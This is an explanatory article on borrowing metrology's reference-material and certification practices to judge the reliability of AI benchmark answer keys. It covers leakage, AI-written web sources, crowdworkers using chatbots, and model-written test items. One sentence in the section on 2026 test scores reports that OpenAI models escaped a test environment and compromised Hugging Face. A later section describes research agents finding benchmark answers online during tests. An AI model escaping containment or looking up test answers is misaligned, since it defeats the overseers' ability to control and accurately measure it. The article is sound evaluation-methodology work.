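# Trusted reference standards for evaluating AI when data is increasingly synthetic

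## What reference standards are and why AI testing needs them

A reference standard is an object, sample or procedure with a value known well enough to check other measurements against. Metrology, the science of measurement, supplies such standards to chemists, engineers and hospitals. People who test AI systems also compare results with something they assume is right, usually a list of recorded answers, but they seldom know how accurate those answers are.

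When a city laboratory tests drinking water for lead, a low reading may mean that the water is clean or that the instrument is broken. The laboratory needs a reference sample to know that its test works, as John Molloy, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out in NIST's account of its most popular samples. It can buy NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1643f* (2025), a bottle of about 250 millilitres of acidified water with certified amounts of 29 elements, including lead at 18.303 ± 0.081 micrograms per kilogram. NIST certifies the lead value until 1 August 2027, ties it to the unit of mass in the International System of Units (SI), and names the sources of error behind its uncertainty. The laboratory has grounds to trust its tap water readings if the instrument reads 18.3 on this sample, but has a problem to fix first if it reads 15.

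To test an AI model, an evaluator asks it hundreds or thousands of questions, compares its responses with recorded answers and reports the share that match. The recorded answers usually come without a certificate stating their error rate or expiry date, and often there is no record of who or what produced them. When a response differs from the recorded answer, the evaluator normally counts the response as wrong.

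The parallel with the water laboratory is inexact in one respect. The laboratory uses a reference to check its instrument, then measures the unknown with that instrument. In AI testing, the questions, recorded answers and scoring program together make up the instrument, and the model is the unknown. To copy the laboratory, an evaluator would have to check the test itself before using it on any model.

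### How an AI test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. An answer key records the correct answer to each item. The evaluator gives the items to the model, and a grader compares each response with the key. The score is usually the percentage of responses the grader marks correct.

A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice items. Open-ended items allow many correct responses, so the grader uses a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. The grader is often a language model, called an AI grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also tells them to define beforehand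 what they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Metrologists call this the measurand. A score of 80% is evidence about the measurand, but it is weak evidence if the items or the answer key are poor.

"Ground truth" is the usual name for the answers or labels that a test treats as correct, and what it is based on depends on the subject. For a factual item, such as the year the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed, the answer key is correct if it matches what happened (the bridge collapsed in 1967). For a coding item, the ground truth is typically a set of small tests that the program must pass. A computer can check whether the program passes, but somebody had to write the tests, and they may miss a bug or require a feature that the task never mentioned. For matters of judgement, such as whether a summary is good, the key may be based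 only on the opinions of the people who labelled it. If three of five raters preferred one summary, the key records that summary as the better one and leaves out the disagreement.

Metrologists also assign categories, but they state how confident they are in them. If an answer key doesn't include confidence levels, its users have to treat every entry as certain. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, gives the example of a laboratory that might report one position in a strand of DNA as adenine with 93% probability, guanine with 4%, cytosine with 2% and thymine with 1%. NIST graded its confidence in the species of a *Ginkgo biloba* reference sample on a four-step scale, and it certifies an identity only at the top step.

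### Leakage and loss of independence

People use the word "contamination" for two different faults in AI tests, and the faults need different cures.

Leakage occurs when test items, or close variants of them, reach a model before or during the test. A model that has trained on the questions can recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls leakage "contamination" and suggests keeping questions, answers or both private. Physical reference samples barely have this problem. NIST prints the lead value, 18.303, on a certificate anyone can read, which does no harm because a spectrometer cannot learn the value as a model can.

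An answer key loses independence when its answers come, directly or indirectly, from AI output. A paid labeller may have pasted the test item into a chatbot, or the document behind a factual answer may be synthetic data, which comes from a model or a program instead of from people or the physical world. Either way, the test partly measures how closely one model agrees with another.

Suppose a model drafted the answer key to a 1,000-item test, got 60 answers wrong, and nobody noticed. Two other models take the test. Both give the right answer on 800 of the 940 items where the key is correct. On the other 60 items, model A, which has much the same training data as the model that drafted the key, gives the key's wrong answer 45 times and the right answer 10 times. Model B gives the key's wrong answer 5 times and the right answer 45 times. Model A scores 84.5% and model B scores 80.5%. But A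 actually answered 810 items correctly and B answered 845, so the test ranks the weaker model first.

Keeping test data secret does not solve this problem. In the summer of 2026 NIST opened a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that tests models on sequestered data, which a custodian holds and developers never see. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the programme starts with image analysis and aims to reduce the overlap between training and test data. Sequestering is a sensible remedy for leakage, but model A would still beat model B by four points if the 1,000 items above were sequestered.

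An answer key can be independent of AI systems and still be compromised if it leaks into their training data. Suppose a chemist measures the boiling points of 500 new compounds and posts the table online. No AI system helped produce the answers, but once developers copy the table into their training data, a high score may show only that a model memorized it. Measuring the same boiling points again would not help, because the evaluator needs compounds that no model has seen. The quickest way to get unseen questions is to have a model write new ones every month, along with the answers, but then the answer key is no longer independent.

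### Four practices from metrology

NIST's *SRM Definitions*, following the 2026 international standard, defines a reference material as one that is "sufficiently homogeneous and stable" in some property and fit for its intended use. Every bottle in a batch has to be alike, and the value has to stay the same from year to year. A certified reference material also has a certificate stating at least one certified value, with its uncertainty and traceability. Ideally, the material also behaves in the measurement as real samples do, which metrologists call commutability. Until 2020, NIST used the term "information value" for a number with no uncertainty attached, and most AI answer keys would belong in that class. The *reference material* entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), allows a laboratory to use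 a given material in a given measurement for either calibration or quality assurance, but not both. AI developers keep training data and test data apart for much the same reason.

JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry defines traceability as the property of a measurement result by which one can relate the result to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the measurement uncertainty. For lead in water, the chain runs from the city laboratory's reading to the NIST bottle, then to weighed portions of NIST's single-element solutions, and then to the SI unit of mass. Only results can be traceable, so a laboratory cannot gain traceability by buying a good instrument. The JCGM also warns that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for the job.

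AI scores are counts, and a count needs a reference that defines what is being counted. Possolo and colleagues describe a technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells. Counting the cells is straightforward, but deciding which ones qualify requires a definition of a neutrophil, which the SI does not provide. They propose a varied collection of images, with descriptions of the identifying features, as the reference. Similarly, a score of 63 correct answers out of 100 depends on a definition of "correct". The SI therefore cannot supply the whole reference for an AI score, and the realistic aim is a reference that the relevant community recognises and accepts.

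In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. If nine of ten laboratories agree on a water sample, the tenth probably has a problem, although all ten could share a bias. NIST's *Reference materials* page describes samples for these comparisons, including materials for mpox and H5N1 bird flu. The samples typically come without assigned values. Two teams that run the same benchmark on the same model can also get different scores if they word the prompt differently or use different graders. Governments have begun to try similar joint tests of AI.

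An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, how large each one is, and how they combine. For the lead value, NIST combined the uncertainties from the weighing, the spectrometer measurement, the bias of the method and the stability of the water. The total, expressed as a standard deviation, is called the standard uncertainty and is about 0.04 micrograms per kilogram here. Multiplying it by a coverage factor of 2 gives the expanded uncertainty, the 0.081 on the certificate, and an interval of about 95% from 18.222 to 18.384. AI evaluators are working on part of this. NIST has published a statistical method for putting uncertainties on benchmark scores and illustrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks. But statistical error bars alone are not enough, because sixty wrong answers in an answer key change the score without widening the error bar unless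 someone includes them in the budget.

It is debatable how far these practices can carry over to AI. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and resembles a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare. He attributes this gap to the difficulty of measuring AI. Lengths can be added using well-established rules, but attributes such as capability and fairness overlap and lack clear definitions. Models also change with further training, and their abilities can be observed only indirectly, through test performance that shifts with context. A bottle of water doesn't present these difficulties, which is a reason to consider each practice separately.

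### Who runs the measurement system

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards. Each country has one, according to *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Germany's is PTB, South Korea's is KRISS, and the United States has NIST. NIST sells more than 1,300 reference materials, including a notched steel bar the size of a little finger that laboratories use to check over 2,000 impact-testing machines a year. Customers pay partly for NIST's neutrality. According to NIST, the few companies that make infant formula prefer not to buy their reference formula from a competitor. AI companies are in roughly the same position when they use benchmarks published by their rivals.

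Accreditation bodies formally recognise that a laboratory is competent at specific tasks, but this does not mean they approve the products it tests. NIST does not certify the traceability of other people's results, except in a few official programmes. As Possolo and colleagues explain, whoever supplies a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses the result must assess that claim.

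The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sits above the national institutes. It is a treaty organisation outside Paris with 64 member states and a permanent staff of about 70. Under an arrangement it hosts, 259 institutes demonstrate that their standards and certificates are equivalent, so that a calibration in Seoul can be accepted in Berlin. Its governing conference, in which each state has one vote, last met in October 2026. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) records that the conference passed a resolution on the digital transformation of metrology.

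These bodies have cautiously started to look at AI. The working group that writes the international guide to uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, after which it wanted, among other things, terminology that both fields recognise. The committee also sent a fourth edition of the vocabulary to a vote, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The new edition has a fuller treatment of properties that are categories rather than quantities, and most answer keys consist of such properties. NPL acknowledges that metrological rigour is slow, that the institutes have far less money and staff than the technology companies, and that other organisations should probably handle routine conformity assessment of AI systems.

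### What rests on test scores in 2026

Buyers use AI test results to choose products. On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. It calls benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument", particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise. These organisations are also the least able to notice errors in a benchmark's answer key. The announcement also says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

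Policymakers and regulators are also pressing harder for independent tests before companies deploy advanced systems, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes in its coverage of the blind-testing programme. The pressure grew after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (that results hold under real-world conditions) and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Reproducibility is probably the easiest of these to show. A test with sixty wrong answers in its key can still be reproducible, because a second run against the same key will give nearly the same score. Showing validity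 requires checking how often the key is wrong.

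## How AI-generated content reaches test data

An answer key can lose its value in five main ways, at any stage from the source document to the model's answer. Test items leak into training data, often as reworded copies. Evaluators take facts from web pages that an AI model wrote. People paid to label data ask a chatbot for the labels instead. Some evaluators have a model write both the items and the answers. Finally, a model with web search can find the answers during the test.

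Several teams have measured how much leakage raises scores. Researchers have mostly measured how common AI text is on web pages and in paid labelling, and nobody knows how many answer keys that text has corrupted.

### Leakage into training data

Once a publisher puts a benchmark online, copies spread to code repositories, exam-preparation sites and forums, and from there into training data. Developers try to prevent this by deleting training documents that share text with a test item. The filter for GPT-3 looked for a shared run of 13 words and the one for GPT-4 looked for a shared string of 50 characters, so a reworded copy gets past both.

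Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of test items. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They took the closest matches to each test item and had a Gemini model judge whether learning from the match would be enough to solve the item. They found at least one of these "semantic duplicates" for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

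The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain, and a student who learned to do this from a textbook would not be cheating. It matters more whether the copies inflate a model's score beyond any real improvement in its ability.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded copies of items from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. They copied only half of the puzzles, four times each, to match the rate of duplicates they had estimated from MBPP. On the other half, which the models had not seen in any form, accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than for comparison models trained the same way without the copies. One of the models, Olmo 3, did no better on a separate test of detective puzzles, so it had probably learned the style of MuSR and not how to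 reason. However, it scored close to chance on that test, which makes this evidence weaker. Part of Olmo 3's advantage on MuSR also arose because its comparison model got worse during training.

The effect varies between benchmarks. In separate experiments, reworded copies of logic-grid puzzles barely helped. Copies of MBPP items, however, also raised the score on another coding test from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. Still, the MuSR result is a problem for an evaluator who publishes half of a benchmark and keeps the other half secret, because copies of the public half can raise scores on both halves.

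Exact copies of test items can distort scores more. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) deliberately added test items to the training data of small models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 29% to 95% on classifying sentences as positive or negative, but only from 5% to 14% on arithmetic word problems. Random guessing would score 50% on the first test, so the original model was probably not answering in the required form, and some of the gain came from learning to do so.

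### Ways to detect leakage

Evaluators have four main ways to look for leakage, and each misses something.

The developers' filters look for **text overlap**. This method requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private, and it misses rewordings. Looser matching helps a little. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool for very large collections of text, lists 36 test items that only the tool's approximate search flagged. Manual checks confirmed that the meaning of several had leaked.

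**Planted marker strings.** A publisher can put a unique random string, often called a canary, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. If it can, the model was almost certainly trained on one of the files. But a student who pastes a question into a forum will not include the string, so a model that cannot complete it may still have been trained on the benchmark's questions.

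**Membership tests** look for signs that a model has memorized a text, for example by checking whether it assigns a much higher probability to the published wording of an item than to a paraphrase. They can work without access to the training data. But they generally depend on exact wording, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out, so they are unlikely to detect that a model learned from reworded copies.

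**Comparison with newly written items.** If a model does much worse on new items of the same kind, the old ones have probably leaked. But it is hard to make the new items equally difficult. In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the items of five older benchmarks around recent news. Scores fell by an average of 3.6% for eight open models and 5.4% for three proprietary ones, all now old. Zhao and colleagues suspect leakage, but say the new subject matter may also have made some items harder. Five linguists checked samples of the rewritten items and judged 94% to 97% of the labels accurate. Wrong labels could therefore explain a good part of the drop, unless the original labels were wrong just as often.

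A new item can also depend on an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a November 2025 claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age of 30 for senators.

### AI text in source documents

Evaluators often create a factual test question by picking a web page, writing a question about it and recording the page's answer. If an AI model wrote the page, the answer key is no longer independent of AI. The risk depends partly on how much of the web is AI-written.

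*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest estimate, based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers also use for training. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

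AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of pages only in English contain AI text, compared with 17% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. If an evaluator wrote 1,000 test items from random .com pages, about 295 would come from pages with AI text, compared with about 58 if the pages were from .gov sites.

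These figures depend on AI detectors, which make many mistakes. The main detector in the study, Open Pangram, caught 72% of AI text in an English benchmark but only 36% in a multilingual one. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything. A simple correction for both kinds of error is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

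If the detector flags 20% of English pages, the true share is (0.20 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. If it caught only 36% of AI text, the true share would be 49%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for English and error rates that vary by type of page. They had no labelled AI text for many of the languages in their sample, so the non-English figure is especially uncertain.

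A second study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found much less AI text. Open Pangram flagged only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. The study did not correct for detector errors, but those errors cannot easily explain the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of AI pages, the corrected figure is about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages.

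The two teams also differed in other ways that may matter. They used different cut-off scores for calling a page AI-written. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and similar clutter, while the Pew Research Center team analysed all the text on the page. Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall figure, but this understates the uncertainty about the web, because it accounts for the detector errors they modelled but not for choices that may have changed the English figure by a factor of three.

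New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles, and its *Five Percent* describes a sample of 55,400 from Common Crawl. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new articles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025. Evaluators can avoid leakage by writing test items from pages newer than a model's training data, but those pages are the most likely to be AI-written.

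Evaluators also usually find pages through search engines, which may favour AI text. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with answers that people had checked. For each question, they collected ten pages through Google and had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, combine them into 20 new articles. They added these articles one at a time and recorded what reached the top ten search results.

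When two-thirds of the documents were synthetic, about 80% of the top ten results were synthetic. This was true both for BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the search words they contain, and for a ranker based on a language model. The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68% and 71%. The synthetic articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), although another GPT-5 model made that judgement.

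Yu and colleagues also tried articles with deliberately false details. When these made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings, while the language-model ranker kept out nearly all of them. Answer accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%.

The well-written articles are probably the harder problem for a test builder, because checking the answers would reveal no errors even though all 20 articles for a question came from the same ten pages. An evaluator who accepts an answer because three pages agree may be counting one source three times. The experiment may understate the problem, since Yu and colleagues treated all the Google results as free of AI text, and some probably contained it. But the experiment used models from one family to write, rank, answer and judge, so the numbers may not hold for real search engines.

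### Annotators who use AI

Many benchmarks rely on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write answers or choose labels. Some crowdworkers have a chatbot do the task.

Veselovsky and colleagues made the first well-known measurement in 2023. They estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarize a text.

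*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured AI use in a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. The study recorded keystrokes and flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

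The groups were so small that sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin also had no way to confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants shared closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been the same people. Even so, the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, and an evaluator should want to know which platform a benchmark's labels came from.

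Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of them for suspected AI use. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people afterwards was also unreliable, since every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose keystrokes suggested they had used it.

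Some AI-written responses from crowdworkers stay in research data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen such responses. Six of the 44 kept them in their data without treating them differently.

AI use may also defeat the usual quality check, which is to give the same item to several people and trust the label if they agree. If three labellers consult the same chatbot, they will probably agree whether or not the label is right. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI responses resembled each other more than human ones did, averaging 0.54 against 0.35 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When participants were asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other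 participants did.

These studies looked at surveys and other free-text tasks. Benchmarks labelled by doctors or mathematicians may contain much less AI-generated content, but showing this would require keystroke records or supervised labelling.

### Items and labels written by models

Some evaluators use a model instead of crowdworkers to write the test. This is cheap and produces unlimited new items, but the items reflect the model's tendencies.

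In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had several models each create a translation test and grade the results. The tests favoured the models that made them so strongly that each model ranked itself first, even where the other models agreed on a different order. Some of this bias came from the grading, but the texts alone also gave an advantage to the model that wrote them, because each model wrote in its own recognizable style even when told to vary the texts. More diverse texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

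Model-written items can also contain clues that make a test too easy. DetectRL is a benchmark for AI detectors that mixes human text with text from four language models. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found patterns in 98.5% of the benchmark's Claude text that gave it away, mostly openings like "Here is". Some of the other entries were refusals to do the task. A detector trained on this data learned to look for such openings, so a high score on DetectRL is weak evidence that it would recognize AI text on an ordinary web page. Anyone who had read a few dozen entries would have noticed the pattern, which suggests that people using the benchmark seldom look at the data.

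### Answers found during the test

A deep research agent is a model that searches the web over many steps before it answers. If the benchmark is online, the agent may find the answer key.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem on six medical benchmarks. Its main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found pages giving both the question and the answer for about a quarter of the items used from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent got about 95% of these items right, and about 85% of the others. Leaving out the items with exposed answers would lower its score by only about two points, from 87% to 85%. The paper estimates that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% across the benchmarks.

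How often a model finds test answers online is a poor guide to how much they inflate its score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. But it scored 97% with search turned off and 99% with it on, so finding the answers could not have helped much. A weaker model could have gained more from the same pages.

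Blocking general websites may not be enough either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the MedQA questions. But it found the answers 78% of the time on another benchmark, whose questions came from PubMed articles.

Conversely, a model may already know enough to do without the searching that a test is meant to measure. He et al. examined this in automated fact-checking. They collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. They then compared the evidence in the model's version with the evidence in a professional fact-checker's published article. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures for 17% to 29% of claims.

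When the models checked the same claims with web search, they were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the claims that had matched than on the rest. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the matching claims and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the others, based on a score that gives each type of verdict equal weight.

He and colleagues call this contamination, but some of the difference may be due to difficulty. The two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, yet a claim about a well-known law or event is probably easier to check by any method. Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination also depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Prior knowledge distorts a test of how well a model finds evidence about breaking news, but it is part of the ability being tested if the aim is to know how often the model reaches the right verdict.

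### Effects on scores and rankings

Leakage of test items into training data tends to raise all scores, because most developers train on much the same public web, and it makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose two models can solve 80% and 70% of unseen items, and 300 items in a 1,000-item test have leaked to both. If both recall all 300, they score 86% and 79%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. Looking up answers has a similar effect, but only among models with search, and the benefit depends on which pages their search tools reach.

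AI-written answers in test data bias scores toward particular models. The evidence is strongest for tests written entirely by one model, because researchers have seen models come first on tests they wrote. The same bias is likely when AI text enters through source documents or paid labelling, but nobody has measured it in a major benchmark. An evaluator could start by re-labelling a few hundred items under supervision and checking which models lose the most points.

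Wrong answers in the key also limit how well a test can distinguish the best models. If 60 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. Any model that scores higher must have reproduced some of the errors, so above 94%, a higher score is a sign of a less accurate model.

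## Certifying the answers in a test set

A certified water sample comes with a certificate showing how far its lead value might be off. The equivalent for an AI test would be an answer key with a stated error rate and an explanation of how that rate was estimated. Chemists have a standard procedure for producing such certificates, and geneticists have already used much of it to build an answer key for software.

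### How a laboratory certifies a material

The procedure comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 17034 sets the requirements for producers, and ISO 33405, which replaced ISO Guide 35 in 2024, covers the experiments and statistics. *Matrix Certified Reference Materials* (2025), an encyclopedia entry by chemists at a Polish metals institute, lists the usual stages and says the work often takes years.

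The producer first defines the property to be certified. For lead in water, this is the mass of lead per kilogram of water, which any sound method should be able to measure. Other properties, such as the amount of metal that a particular acid washes out of a soil sample, are defined by the procedure used to measure them, so everyone who uses that soil has to follow the same procedure.

Next, the producer prepares the batch and tests whether its units are alike (homogeneity). An analyst takes bottles from the beginning, middle and end of the filling run and measures each one several times. If the bottles differ by more than the repeat measurements of a single bottle do, the batch is uneven. To test whether the material lasts (stability), the analyst keeps some bottles hot for a few weeks to simulate summer transport by lorry, and others on the shelf for months or years.

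The producer assigns the value only after this, in a step called characterisation. ISO 33405 allows several designs, including a single reference method in one laboratory. Producers often use two or more methods of proven accuracy, because methods that work differently are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The producer then issues the certificate and keeps checking the material while it is on sale.

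The uncertainty of the certified value has four parts:

u² = u²(characterisation) + u²(between units) + u²(short-term stability) + u²(long-term stability)

Each u is a standard uncertainty. The characterisation term is the uncertainty in the batch average. The between-units term allows for the difference between that average and the value of the bottle a customer receives. The two stability terms cover changes during transport (short-term) and in storage before the expiry date (long-term).

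Suppose the four terms for a lead sample are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 micrograms per kilogram. Their squares add up to 0.0018, so the standard uncertainty is about 0.042 and the expanded uncertainty about 0.085. The largest term contributes half of that sum, while perfect transport would reduce the standard uncertainty only to 0.041. Adding the squares this way is valid only if the four errors are unrelated.

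### A human genome as an answer key

A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA in pieces, and a program called a variant caller works out where that DNA differs from a standard sequence. In the early 2010s, different machines and programs produced substantially different lists for the same person, and nobody could be sure which was right. NIST set up the Genome in a Bottle Consortium with companies, universities and other agencies to establish the correct lists for a few people.

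The consortium began with cells from a Utah woman that biologists had been growing in laboratories for years. Cells pick up mutations as they multiply, so the consortium took the DNA from one large batch. NIST compared vials of the DNA with each other and began selling them in 2015 as a reference material, a grade below a certified reference material.

Each sequencing technology makes characteristic mistakes, so the answer key could not rely on just one. Zook and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating human sequence data sets provides a resource of benchmark SNP and indel genotype calls*, combined 14 data sets from five technologies. Where the data sets disagreed, the researchers looked for signs that some were unreliable at that position, such as DNA fragments that might belong elsewhere in the genome, and relied on the others. If this did not resolve the disagreement, they left the position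 out of the key and recorded the reason.

The exclusions were large. For one of the consortium's later samples, the key in use until about 2020 covered 85% of the standard sequence. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner et al., 2022) describes its replacement, which covers 92%. A program's results in the excluded regions don't affect its score.

The consortium also has outside groups compare their own results with a draft answer key and examine a sample of the disagreements by hand. The draft is good enough if most of these disagreements come from mistakes in the groups' results. Anyone who publishes an AI benchmark could run the same check, and some well-known benchmarks would fail it.

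The US Food and Drug Administration used the second sample, from a man, for a blind test on its precisionFDA platform in 2016. Entrants downloaded raw sequencing data for the Utah woman, whose answers were public, and for the man, whose answers the consortium did not release until after the deadline.

A second challenge in 2020 drew 64 entries from 20 teams. By then the man's answer key was public, so the organizers withheld new keys for his parents. The test was only partly blind, because older, narrower keys for the parents were already available and a son shares half his DNA with each parent. The organizers compared each entry's error rates on the parents and the son, because a program tuned too closely to the son's key should do worse on the parents.

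NIST had released the answers partly so that developers could improve their software. Google trained DeepVariant, a neural network, on the Utah woman's key, and it won an award in the 2016 challenge. The developers trained later versions on most of the consortium's seven genomes and kept one back for testing. Wagner and colleagues then used DeepVariant's output as one of many inputs to their new key, so the new key depended partly on a program trained on the old one. The other inputs would probably have exposed any error DeepVariant had picked up from the old key, but this check is weaker than it would be if every input were independent.

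### The same steps for an AI test

An evaluator would first define the property, such as the ability to answer graduate-level chemistry questions that have one defensible answer. AI scores usually depend on the prompt, the tools and the time allowed, so the certificate would have to state the procedure, as with the acid-washed soil.

The batch is the pool of items, and the units are the forms, or versions of the test, that an evaluator makes by shuffling and dividing the pool. If one laboratory uses form A and another uses form B, their scores are comparable only if the forms are equally hard. Running a dozen models on both forms would show whether they are. Comparing kinds of item within a form is also useful, because a small change in the mix can move the score.

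Test files can change in transport to a model. A conversion between formats can drop a minus sign or an image. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes how the company runs a 1,000-question exam in which 272 questions include images. A model that cannot accept images receives only the text of those questions, and the company still grades it on all 1,000. This rule is fair for comparing products, but it makes the score a poor measure of what a text-only model knows.

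Answers can also become outdated, for example when the recommended drug changes after a medical question is written, and questions can leak. A certificate for a test set therefore needs an expiry date, and somebody needs to monitor the questions until then. Artificial Analysis already does some of this with its own knowledge test. It cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removed the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

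Most benchmarks fall short in value assignment. Usually one person writes the question and the answer, and a reviewer reads both. In the chemists' procedure, two or more experts would work out the answer without seeing the proposed one, preferably by different routes, such as a calculation and a search of published measurements. Three experts who look up the answer in the same textbook have used only one method. The answer also has to rest on something besides expert judgment, such as a measurement or a proof.

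ISO 33405 does not cover statistical methods for the homogeneity and stability of qualitative properties, and most recorded answers are qualitative. ISO 33406 has more on qualitative properties. But the share of wrong answers in an answer key is a number, so the four-part formula can be applied to it.

Suppose experts re-answer a random 200 items from a pool of 1,000 and find 10 wrong keys. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points from sampling. If the evaluator randomly splits the pool into two forms of 500, each form's error rate will typically differ from the pool's by 0.7 points. Damage in transit contributes 0.2 points of uncertainty and answers going out of date contribute 0.5, though both figures are guesses. The combined standard uncertainty is √(1.4² + 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.5²), or about 1.7 points, and the expanded uncertainty is about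 3.3 points.

The certificate would give an error rate of 5% ± 3.3 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from checking only 200 of the 1,000 items, and auditing all of them would remove that part. The experts' own mistakes, which this example does not include, would remain.

### What audits of answer keys have found

For years, the first score developers quoted was from MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports an expert review of 5,700 of its questions, 100 per subject, and estimates that 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors. The errors cluster in certain subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the reviewed questions contained errors.

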